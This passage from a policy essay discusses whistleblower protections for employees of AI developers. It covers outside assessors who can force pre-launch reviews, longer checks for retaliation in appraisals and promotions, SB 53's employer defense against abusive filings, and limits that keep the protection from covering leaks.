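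An assessor who receives a concern must also be able to act on it before the launch. If assessors can only publish a report later, after the company has removed confidential information, employees can tell someone sympathetic about a concern but still have no way to delay the launch. A developer could let an assessor force a review on an employee's behalf. The request would then come from the assessor, and the launch team would not need to know that an employee was involved.

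### Later checks, and the fear of abuse

Retaliation often comes slowly, through a poor appraisal the next year or a promotion that doesn't happen. In some cases OpenAI promises to check for it about a month after a case closes, which is too early to catch most of it. The NRC's experience shows the need for a longer check on appraisals and promotions, which should also cover pay.

Statistics won't help much to detect retaliation at first. If 20% of staff are normally promoted in a year, a company would expect two promotions among ten people who had forced reviews. But even if managers treated all ten fairly, there is about an 11% chance that none would be promoted. So someone has to read the individual decisions and compare them with decisions about similar colleagues. That person also needs to know who filed, which is awkward if the filing was anonymous. An outside lawyer or ombudsman could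 hold the names and check the decisions without telling managers whose careers were being followed.

Employers reasonably worry that an engineer who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a concern the day before and then call the dismissal retaliation. SB 53 gives companies a workable defense, because an employer wins if it can prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A manager with six months of written warnings can prove that, while one who first notices poor performance the week after a hold will struggle to. Requiring someone outside the team to approve any dismissal within a year of a filing would add some delay and paperwork, but companies could still dismiss bad employees.

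Someone could attach secret designs to a review request to pass them to an outsider, or call an ordinary leak a safety disclosure after the fact. The rule should therefore protect only what a person sends to the named recipients, along with any other disclosure the law protects. Mira doesn't need to send her transcripts outside the company if someone inside has to test them. Employees have less reason to seek outside help on Signal when their concerns get a prompt and independent answer.
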